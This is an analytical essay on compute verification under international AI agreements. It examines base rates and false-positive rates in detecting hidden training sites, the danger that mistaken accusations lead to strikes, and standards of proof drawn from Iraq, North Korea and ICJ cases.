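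The example treats sites as if they were picked at random. Analysts investigate places they already have reason to suspect, so the share of guilty sites among them should be much higher than two in 1,000. However, broad screening is also a current proposal. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation.

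China has a motive to compete in AI and many chips that others cannot account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total and enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 each. The smugglers broke American export controls, not an AI treaty, and their customers may have wanted the chips for ordinary business. The chips are therefore better evidence that China could supply a hidden project than that it would start one.

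Suppose analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that such a state has one hidden training site among 250 candidates. That is roughly the number of AI data centres that the intelligence company Strider attributes to China's national network in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). If analysts have no reason to suspect one site more than another, each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being the hidden project. This is the same probability as in the original example, so one flag again raises it to 3.5 per cent. Even if analysts were 90 per cent sure that the state was cheating, one flag would raise the probability for that site to only about 6 per cent.

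Evidence that narrows down the location is much more useful. In the table, suspicion of the state stays at 50 per cent while there are fewer and fewer sites where the project could be. In the last column, half of the falsely flagged sites fail both tests for the same reason.

| Possible locations | Starting probability for each site | After one test | After two independent tests | After two overlapping tests |
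|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 39% | 6% |
| 25 | 2% | 27% | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 97% | 77% |

Good detective work can therefore make accusations much more reliable, but analysts should count each clue only once. If they chose the 25 sites because the owners had bought chips in secret, they cannot later cite the same purchases as a separate test that the sites failed, because that would multiply the odds twice for one fact.

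### Nobody knows the base rate

The suspicion also needs evidence, and hidden AI training has no record of past violations to provide it. Even nuclear analysts, who have decades of inspections to learn from, face this problem when technology changes quickly. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that analysts lack the data to assign confident probabilities to AI's effects on secret weapons programmes and on the means of detecting them.

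The available figures for AI are personal guesses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a member of the team that proposed Plan A, an American-Chinese agreement, suggests that the likelihood of either country even attempting a significant covert project "may also be low". But the essay also gives a probability of about 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the agreement, or be on track to, within ten years. The chance of an attempt must be at least that high, since any such project requires one.

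The essay also cites an estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, which is very roughly 100,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such a project exists, and there are 1,000 candidate sites. If the project puts all its chips at one site, the average candidate has a 0.02 per cent chance of hosting hidden chips. If it divides them between ten sites, the chance is 0.2 per cent. After three independent flags against a site, the chance would rise to 54 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

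These averages include cases where no hidden site exists. If the chance of a covert project is 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance that there is no site to find, and every flag is then false, however many tests agree.

Iraq shows what can happen when analysts start with too much suspicion. An analyst who is 80 per cent sure of guilt needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 to become 90 per cent sure. One who starts at 0.2 per cent needs a ratio of about 4,500. Both may tell a minister that they are "90 per cent confident", but the first analyst's confidence comes almost entirely from what she believed before she saw the evidence. Readers of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq could not tell how much of its confidence came from prior belief.

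An agency could guard against this by reporting its starting probability separately from the strength of its evidence, and by showing how its conclusion would change if the starting probability were ten times lower. Ministers would then know whether they were relying on the evidence or on the agency's opinion of the accused state.

### How to measure the errors

A regime could measure a test's false-positive rate before it accused anyone, though it could not measure the base rate. Auditors would choose sites that inspectors had already examined from the inside and cleared, mix them into the analysts' normal work, and count how many the analysts flagged. The analysts must not know which sites are part of the audit, or they will treat those sites differently.

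A small audit could expose a bad test but could not prove that a test was very good. If analysts flag none of *n* innocent sites, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that:

**false-positive rate < 3 / *n*, approximately**

If auditors tested sixty innocent sites without a mistake, they could therefore conclude that the false-positive rate was below 5 per cent. In the original example, a single test would need a rate below about 0.18 per cent for a flagged site to be more likely guilty than innocent. Showing that would take nearly 1,700 innocent sites tested without a mistake, which is more than the upper end of Pilz and Heim's range for the total number of data centres above 10 megawatts. Auditors could include other buildings, but those might be easier to clear.

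The same audit could show whether the tests tend to fail together, provided that auditors ran all of them on the same sites. In a sample of 200 innocent sites, the satellite test would flag about ten. The electricity test would usually flag none or one of those ten if its errors were independent of the satellite test's, but about five if half of the errors had a common cause. If the errors were independent, both tests would flag five or more of the same sites in fewer than one in 10,000 audits, so a sample of 200 sites could be enough to show that analysts were wrong to multiply the two results together.

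The CIA could have tried something similar with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Its analysts could have applied the same reasoning to orders from the other countries that made rockets from that alloy, without being told who the buyers were. They would have learned how often they mistook rocket parts for centrifuge parts.

The regime needs planted cases to measure how many guilty sites the tests miss. A few officials from both sides could secretly authorise a team to set up an undeclared AI site and hide it as well as possible. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site at $9 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that building a site with 10,000 would cost about $450 million. It would be cheaper to borrow an existing data centre, remove it from the register and let its operator disguise it. Twenty such exercises would give only a rough estimate. If analysts found 18 of the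 sites, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent.

Officials could also plant misleading evidence about innocent sites, such as an informant's false report or a secretive but lawful order for chips. This would test whether analysts can clear innocent sites as well as detect hidden training. The officials would have to withdraw every planted report and make sure that no assessment still relied on it. American agencies failed to do this with the fabricator Harith's report in 2002.

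The hardest problem for auditors is finding innocent sites that resemble the ones an agency would suspect. Owners who volunteer for an audit probably keep good records and have little to hide, whereas an agency is most likely to suspect military bases, intelligence services and companies that guard their trade secrets. Suppose a country has 1,000 innocent sites, and a test flags none of the 900 ordinary ones but half of the 100 secretive ones. The test's false-positive rate is 5 per cent overall but 50 per cent for secretive sites such as military data centres. An audit that left out the secretive sites would find a rate of zero. Auditors would need to examine some of these sites from the inside, which is the access governments will be least willing to allow.

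## How could a false accusation against an AI project lead to force?

Under current proposals, a state could attack a suspected AI project on its own judgement, before anyone else had checked the evidence. The proposals are meant to stop anyone from rushing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a rush is dangerous enough, simply weighing the harm of an attack against the harm of doing nothing can favour attacking sites that are almost certainly innocent.

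### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would start with spying and could escalate to covert sabotage and then to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, and they recommend inspections so that states can leave ordinary data centres alone.

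Under MAIM, a project is in danger as soon as any one rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so the most suspicious rival sets the standard of proof. If five rivals each had an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging an innocent project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that rumours could cause such fears. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that states would probably threaten projects they "perceived as imminent threats". A state would therefore make the same threat even if it had misjudged the project.

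*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence deserves particular attention if there is substantive evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's dominance, is imminent. But it warns of military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Better security could therefore make a mistaken attack more destructive, because a company can recover more easily from a computer virus than from a missile strike.

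### What a draft treaty would permit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that permits the use of force. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

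The draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change. It must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such actions anyway, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer to cheats and harder to misuse.

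Other provisions would make a mistaken attack easier. The draft's definitions do not specify what counts as credible evidence. They also treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An unauthorised run of that size would count as an attempt to build something able to destroy humanity.

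Suppose the United States suspects a Chinese military data centre of hidden AI training, but the site contains only ordinary computers. Under the draft treaty, China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. It replies that the site is lawful but secret. The United States asks for an inspection, which needs China's consent because the two countries must both agree to every decision the Executive Council makes. China refuses in order to protect military secrets, and American analysts take the refusal as a sign of guilt. The United States then declares the case urgent, skips sanctions and sabotages the site. The Council must review the attack afterwards, but it cannot condemn the United States without American agreement.

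An innocent state would also struggle to end the attacks. It could surrender its lawful chips, but it could not shut down a secret project that it never had. It would have to hope that the coalition or the attacker accepted that the project did not exist. Iraq had the same problem when the United States demanded that it give up weapons that no longer existed.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Protective Actions, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, but the Iraq Survey Group later found that it no longer had an active WMD programme by then. The precedent shows that states will use force to stop a weapons programme even when the programme no longer exists.

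### How sure should an attacker be?

Let *p* be the probability that a project is guilty, *F* the harm of striking an innocent project, and *M* the harm of sparing a guilty one. On average, striking causes harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding back causes harm of *pM*. Striking is therefore the less harmful choice when:

***p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

If *M* is 99 times *F*, the threshold is 1 per cent. A site that has failed one satellite test has a 3.5 per cent chance of being guilty, which is well above the threshold. About 96 in 100 attacks on such sites would hit innocent targets.

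In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, the satellite test flagged about 50 innocent sites and 1.8 guilty ones. Anyone following the rule would strike them all, because the expected harm from striking is 50*F*, compared with about 178*F* from sparing them. If *M* were more than 499 times *F*, the threshold would fall below 0.2 per cent, the average site's probability of guilt before any test. Anyone following the rule would then destroy all 1,000 sites with no evidence against any of them. Someone who thinks a hidden project could cause human extinction might easily set *M* that high.

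### The one per cent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes similar reasoning to Dick Cheney. In November 2001 George Tenet told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to Suskind, reading from his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government should respond as if it were "a certainty". Cheney reportedly added that the issue was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

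Suskind objects in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the one per cent doctrine separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that almost anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration did not act on every such threat. It concludes that the doctrine served to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis.

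The decision rule is more careful than the doctrine, because its threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 1 per cent chance that a scientist is helping terrorists build a bomb is a good reason to question him, since questioning an innocent man does little harm, but a much weaker reason to bomb his laboratory. The doctrine treats 1 per cent as a certainty, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. The doctrine also assumes that analysts can tell a 1 per cent chance from one in a thousand, and for hidden AI training nobody knows the base rate that closely.

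### What the simple calculation leaves out

Attacking has less benefit because a guilty project might fail to produce anything dangerous, and a strike might fail to stop it. A mistaken strike could also start a war, or persuade the victim to leave the treaty and build the system it was falsely accused of building. The table starts with a catastrophe 99 times as harmful as the direct damage from a mistaken strike, and uses invented probabilities to show how much these possibilities matter.

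| Assumption | Probability of guilt needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| A guilty project would certainly cause the catastrophe, and a strike would certainly prevent it | 1% |
| A guilty project has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe | 9% |
| The same, and a strike has only a 50% chance of stopping the project | 17% |
| As in the first row, but a mistaken strike has a 10% chance of leading to the same catastrophe | 10% |
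| All three complications together | 69% |

The risk that a mistaken strike will bring on the catastrophe matters most when the catastrophe is very bad, because it makes *F* grow with *M*. With a 10 per cent risk, the threshold cannot fall below about 9 per cent, however large *M* is. The table assumes that only an innocent state would react so dangerously. If a guilty state would too, the strike in the last row would do more harm than good even if the attacker were certain of guilt.

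To limit this risk, the draft treaty forbids members to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. But a government that had just lost a data centre in an attack based on a false accusation would probably not consider the attack measured.

The rule also assumes that the only choices are to strike or do nothing. The next table adds inspection as a third choice, for a site with a 3.5 per cent chance of guilt. It returns to the simple assumptions behind the 1 per cent threshold, and also assumes that an inspection does 1 per cent as much harm as a mistaken strike, never finds an innocent site guilty, and stops 80 per cent of guilty projects in time.

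| Choice | Expected harm, in units of *F* |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.47 |
| Strike now | 0.97 |
| Inspect first, and strike only if inspectors find a violation | 0.70 |

Inspection wins here even though it lets a fifth of guilty projects through.

Repeated strikes on innocent sites would also give a state less reason to obey the rules if it expected to be attacked anyway. If analysts screened every site once a year and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent ones each time, independently, about 40 per cent of innocent sites would be flagged at least once in ten years. A state that expected attacks might also hide or fortify its lawful data centres, which would make them look more suspicious and make the next accusation harder to check.

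### What if there is no time to check?

Supporters of early action can reply that AI may advance too quickly for inspections. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft treaty's limit in about a day and a half, well before the five-day deadline for an explanation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a state that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. In 2002, by contrast, the American agencies thought an Iraqi bomb was years away.

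In the example, inspecting does less harm than striking only if it stops at least 72 per cent of guilty projects in time. If half of the guilty projects would finish before inspectors arrived, an immediate strike would do less harm under the same simple assumptions. But if a mistaken strike also had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the catastrophe, striking would be worse than doing nothing.

A project can also break the treaty's limit without being days away from superintelligence. Models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous AI. That caution is sensible when deciding what to ban, but it makes a violation alone weak evidence of an emergency. An attacker who claims there is no time needs evidence that the project exists and is nearly finished.

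An accuser could also ask the suspected state to cut the site's power while inspectors travel there. Satellites might confirm that the building had cooled. The shutdown would take away a guilty operator's advantage of speed, at least at that site, and would delay an innocent operator's work by a few days.

### Who might make a false accusation?

A state with an approved AI project would benefit if the regime shut down its rivals' data centres, and a company could benefit in the same way from accusing a competitor. Such accusations may still be true, and competitors may know the most about each other's work, but these motives are a reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

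The draft treaty protects whistleblowers who act in good faith and offers them and their families asylum. The CIA thought Curveball wanted asylum too. Scher and colleagues also mention paying informants, but worry that states may see this as bribing their citizens to betray them. Scher suggests the American securities regulator's scheme as a model. It pays informants a share of the penalties it collects, so a liar earns nothing unless the case succeeds. Asylum has no such safeguard against liars, because a genuine whistleblower may need asylum before anyone can check the story.

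Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to run a secret project and see which researchers try to join. Another country's spies might detect the recruitment and mistake the sting for a real project. The investigators would have to warn other governments without alerting the people they wanted to catch.

AI can also help people fabricate intelligence. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) warns that an informant could give a language model the names and structure of an organisation, along with his own past reports, and get plausible false intelligence back. Fabricators used to need an intelligence agency's help to make convincing fake photographs, videos and documents, but any of them can now do it with AI tools. Mulligan says that agents "may already" be doing this but gives no confirmed case.

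The forger of the Niger letters got dates, laws and officials' names wrong. A language model could have caught many of those mistakes. Suppose half of honest informants could supply a convincing document, compared with one liar in 100. An honest informant would be 50 times as likely as a liar to supply one, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. If AI let one liar in five produce an equally convincing document, the ratio would fall to 2.5. Investigators would then need to rely more on details that a liar could not have known or invented, or on physical access to the site.

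### The accusations against Chinese developers

Nobody has yet accused a company of breaking an exclusive regime, because none exists. The closest recent cases are claims that Chinese AI companies trained models on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which the United States bans from export to China.

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the report cited six unnamed people. They said dealers had sent the chips legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, waited until Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested them, then dismantled the servers and smuggled them into China.

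DeepSeek denied the accusation and said it was training its next model on Nvidia's older H800 chips and Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" and called the story "far-fetched", though it promised to pursue any tip. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in denying the story, because evidence of smuggling could lead to stricter export rules.

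In February 2026 an unnamed American official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew, so outsiders could not tell whether the claim confirmed The Information's story or repeated it. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy criticised American export controls without addressing the claim.

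The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. DeepSeek may well have had a reason to do that, but anyone who accepted the prediction could no longer treat a lack of such signs as evidence of innocence. Analysts who assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons likewise learned nothing from failed searches.

Better evidence appeared in November 2026. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* describes a study by Unemployment Labs, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, a developer fills a model with starting numbers whose pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generated them. Traces of this pattern remain in the finished model. The researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

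The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right every time. By the rule for audits that find no mistakes, this shows only that its error rate is probably below about 12 per cent. But earlier models from the same companies showed traces of older Nvidia chips, and they reproduced two of the Chinese models' patterns on Blackwell chips. Other researchers can also examine the published models, but nobody outside the government could check the official's claim.

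The study makes it likely that the companies used Blackwell chips, but it does not show that anyone smuggled them. The traces identify the chips that generated the starting numbers, but the companies could have used others for the rest of the training. The chips could also have been abroad. Until 16 November 2026, American rules covered where a chip went but not who used it, so a company in Shenzhen could lawfully rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet, according to Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere*. A White House adviser said Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

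DePue claimed more than his study showed. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes his claim of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on chips "barred from export to China". A reader could easily take this as proof of smuggling, but the study could not establish where the chips were.

Chip smuggling happens. American prosecutors have broken up an operation that sent over $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, later told senators he thought smuggled computers contained the company's chips. These facts make an accusation against a particular company more plausible, but they are not evidence about that company.

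American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, since 2024 over concerns that it helped send Nvidia chips to China. Its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of advanced AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, a surprising amount for a little-known firm. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found "no evidence of any violations" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, 2026). The inspectors' reports would be much better evidence than the company's account of the inspections.

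The study of the Chinese models was possible only because the companies had published them. A secret project would have no reason to publish its models, so its accusers would probably have to rely on unnamed sources and satellite pictures.

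## What evidence should be required before coercion?

The more harm a response would do to an innocent state, the more proof it should require. Arms-control treaties set conditions for inspections, and international judges demand stronger evidence for graver charges. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues partly reverses this principle. It would allow one member to attack a suspected project on its own judgement, but would require both the United States and China to agree before the site could be inspected.

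### Who can start or stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar procedure, but the treaty is not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The IAEA can request a *special inspection* when the information a state provides does not account for its nuclear material.

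| Arrangement | Who can ask for an inspection | What it takes to go ahead | Can the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours | No |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any member | At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it | Not alone |
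| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The state agrees, or the agency's board demands access | Not legally once the board demands access, but it can keep the door shut |
| Draft AI treaty | Any member | Every member of the Executive Council agrees | Yes, if it sits on the Council |

Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state can cover equipment unrelated to the complaint, and an accuser who abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection. But no member has ever used the procedure, as Scher acknowledges, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would open a secret military site within days.

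The IAEA applied its procedure to a hard case in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites.

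North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and objected to the agency's use of American intelligence. The United States let the IAEA's board see the pictures in a closed meeting, and the board demanded access. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. The IAEA never got its special inspection.

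The evidence against North Korea was much better than the evidence against Iraq ten years later. The inspectors had collected the samples themselves, and a laboratory error in analysing them could not have affected the satellite pictures. Together, the samples and pictures were more than enough to justify a search, though they could not show whether North Korea had hidden a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. The procedure failed because nobody could make North Korea open the sites.

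### How much proof judges demand

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, has never given its standard of proof as a percentage, but its judgements show that it requires more evidence for graver charges.

In 1946, mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty" that the evidence had not reached. It still held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The judges reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines because it had watched the channel so closely.

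The judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct proof would be, but they required inferences that left "no room for reasonable doubt". An accuser who suspects a secret data centre in another country has the same difficulty and could reasonably ask for the same allowance.

The Corfu judgement also limits how an accuser may collect proof. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain also refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not treat this as proof of what the orders contained.

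The *Oil Platforms* case concerned force directly. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, claiming self-defence after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In 2003 the court held that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility and had not done so. Mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines, evidence the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court also rejected Iran's claim, finding that the attacks had not breached the trade treaty under which Iran had sued.

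Those serial numbers pointed to Iran far more specifically than cooling equipment points to banned AI training. If they could not convince the court that an attack was justified, a satellite picture of a data centre's cooling equipment certainly could not. However, Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had not explained what standard of proof it was applying, so a government could not have known in advance how much evidence would be enough.

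The International Court of Justice was clearer in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It said that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it.

A government that fears a fast-moving AI project doesn't have years to examine the evidence, as judges do after the event. The Corfu and Bosnia cases also suggest a way to act sooner. In both, the court rejected the gravest charge but upheld a lesser one that was easier to prove. An AI regime could also rely on a lesser charge. The draft AI treaty requires governments to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors could prove that a cluster was undeclared without proving what it had computed. A university that forgot to register a small cluster would also be in breach, so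 this violation should lead to registration or confiscation, and never to an attack.

### What the draft AI treaty demands

The draft allows a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities but does not define the phrase. Once the Executive Council agrees, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, who come from lists drawn up in advance.

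No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. If all 1,000 data centres in the earlier example were in one country, a satellite test would flag about 52 of them, and 20 inspections would cover only 39 per cent of those. If investigators also required an independent second sign, about four sites would remain, and inspectors could visit them all. The limit gives accusers a good reason to improve their evidence, though it might also protect a state that could create many suspicious-looking decoys.

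Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. The convention requires a large majority to stop an inspection, whereas their draft lets a single Council member stop one. They kept the Council small so that it could act quickly, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The table shows who could block what.

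| Accusation | Who could block an inspection | Who could block an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accuses China | China | Nobody |
| China accuses an American ally | The United States | Nobody |
| The United States accuses a state with no friend on the Council | China, if it wanted to | Nobody |
| A small state accuses China | China | Nobody, though the small state could hardly carry one out |

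Each member judges for itself whether it has the "credible evidence" that Protective Actions require, so nobody could block an attack. A state that failed to get an inspection could still claim a right to attack. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines will persuade members to wait for the Council. But a member would have little reason to wait if another member had just vetoed its request.

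If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft sets no standard of proof for such a finding. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also has no penalty for an abusive inspection request.

Scher later suggested a partial solution, international search warrants approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The host would consent once, to the judge, and could not veto individual searches. Each warrant would also need a written reason, and as cases accumulated, these reasons would define "credible information".

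### A graded scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence: requests for clarification, closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. It does not specify how much evidence each response should require. The table gives proposed standards, which nobody has tested.

| Response | Proof needed | Who decides | The accused state's right of reply | Remedy for a mistake |
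|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential questions | One specific sign, which may come from a secret source | The accuser | Five days to explain | The accuser withdraws the claim and corrects any report that used it |
| Inspection of a named site | Two signs that would not mislead for the same reason | A standing panel of judges and technical experts | It can challenge the request as abusive and shield unrelated secrets | The panel publicly clears the site; an accuser who acted in bad faith pays |
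| Temporary shutdown of the site | The same, plus a reason to think the training could finish before inspectors arrive | The panel, within 12 hours | A hearing within five days, after which the shutdown lapses unless the panel renews it | Compensation for lost computing time |
| Sanctions or confiscation of chips | Inspectors confirm a violation, or the state defies an order to admit them | A large majority of members, without the accuser or the accused | A written defence and a deadline for putting things right | Members lift the sanctions, return the chips and pay for losses |
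| Force | Independent confirmation that a dangerous project exists, and that nothing milder would stop it in time | The UN Security Council, after the panel has examined the evidence | A last hearing and a chance to shut the project down | The attackers publish their evidence and pay full compensation |

Confirmation is independent only if people who do not answer to the accuser have collected their own evidence or examined the original evidence. Agreement between two intelligence services that share an informant would not count. Before inspectors arrive, the accuser should also write down what it expects them to find if the accusation is true and what findings would clear the accused. Otherwise it could explain away any result, as American analysts did with the inspection results from Iraq.

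A mistaken shutdown would kill nobody, and the loss would be small enough to compensate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip in one of its calculations. At that price, five lost days at a site with 10,000 chips would cost about $2.4 million. The real loss could be larger if customers depended on the site, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of a strike.

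The same paper suggests that enforcers could respond to ambiguous evidence by applying part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability. This would deter a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. But it would also punish innocent states when the evidence was misleading, so the scheme penalises only confirmed violations and defiance of an order.

The last row is the weakest part of the scheme. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council decision, so the Council would never authorise force against any of them. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably ignore the veto and claim self-defence. The scheme could not prevent that, but it would give other governments an agreed test for judging the claim.

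### Iraq in February 2003

Under this scheme, the evidence that Colin Powell presented to the Security Council would have justified questions and inspections, but not an invasion.

The aluminium tubes and the reports of nuclear purchases would have justified a search, which was already under way. Inspectors could have used Curveball's story to choose sites, but it could not have justified sanctions or force until someone independent had tested it. Anyone who applied the rule about original documents would have rejected the forged Niger letters.

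Iraq's failure to account for its old chemical weapons was a real breach. It justified more interviews, more searches and continued sanctions, but not force. UN inspectors had confirmed for themselves that the Al Samoud 2 missile broke the rules, so the scheme would have allowed them to confiscate it.

A defender of the war could object that Iraq admitted the inspectors only because it feared an invasion. This is a serious problem for the scheme, because sanctions alone might not have brought the inspectors back. Iraq had kept them out for four years while it was under sanctions. The Security Council could have threatened force to secure access, and suspended the threat while Iraq let inspectors work. That would stretch the scheme by allowing force in response to a refusal, without a confirmed weapons programme. It would still not have permitted the invasion, because in February 2003 Iraq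 was letting the inspectors in.

### How an innocent state could clear itself

An innocent state has to show different things depending on what it is accused of. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, distinguishes undeclared work at a known data centre from hidden data centres.

At a known data centre, the operator would declare what its chips had been doing and let others check. The paper describes several methods:

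- Inspectors pick random segments of the declared work, run them again on chips they trust, and see whether the results match.
- Devices on the network cables record samples of the data passing between chips, which should fit the declared work.
- Sensors measure the chips' power use. If the site was secretly doing something else as well, it would have used more power than the declared work needed, or the declared work would look strangely slow.

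Inspectors could run their tests in a small, jointly guarded computing centre, so the operator would not have to hand over its secrets. The inspectors would control the machines and the accused state would control what left the building, which in the strictest version would be only a "yes" or "no".

An honest operator could still fail a check that repeats its calculations. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and the repeated calculation may not match the original. Operators can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic or fixing the order, but they have to do so before anyone accuses them. They also have to keep records of the work. The paper estimates that storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it with a large model, so a state that feared a false accusation could easily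 afford it.

Power measurements have a margin of error that a cheat could exploit. If the margin were 5 per cent at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, 500 of them could be doing undeclared work. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The paper's methods are meant for violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so finding no violation would not rule out every breach of a limit this low.

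A state accused of hiding a data centre in a particular building can open that building to inspectors. If the accuser names no location, the state would have to prove that no such building exists anywhere, and the best it can do is account for its chips. The United States and Britain demanded roughly this kind of proof from Iraq.

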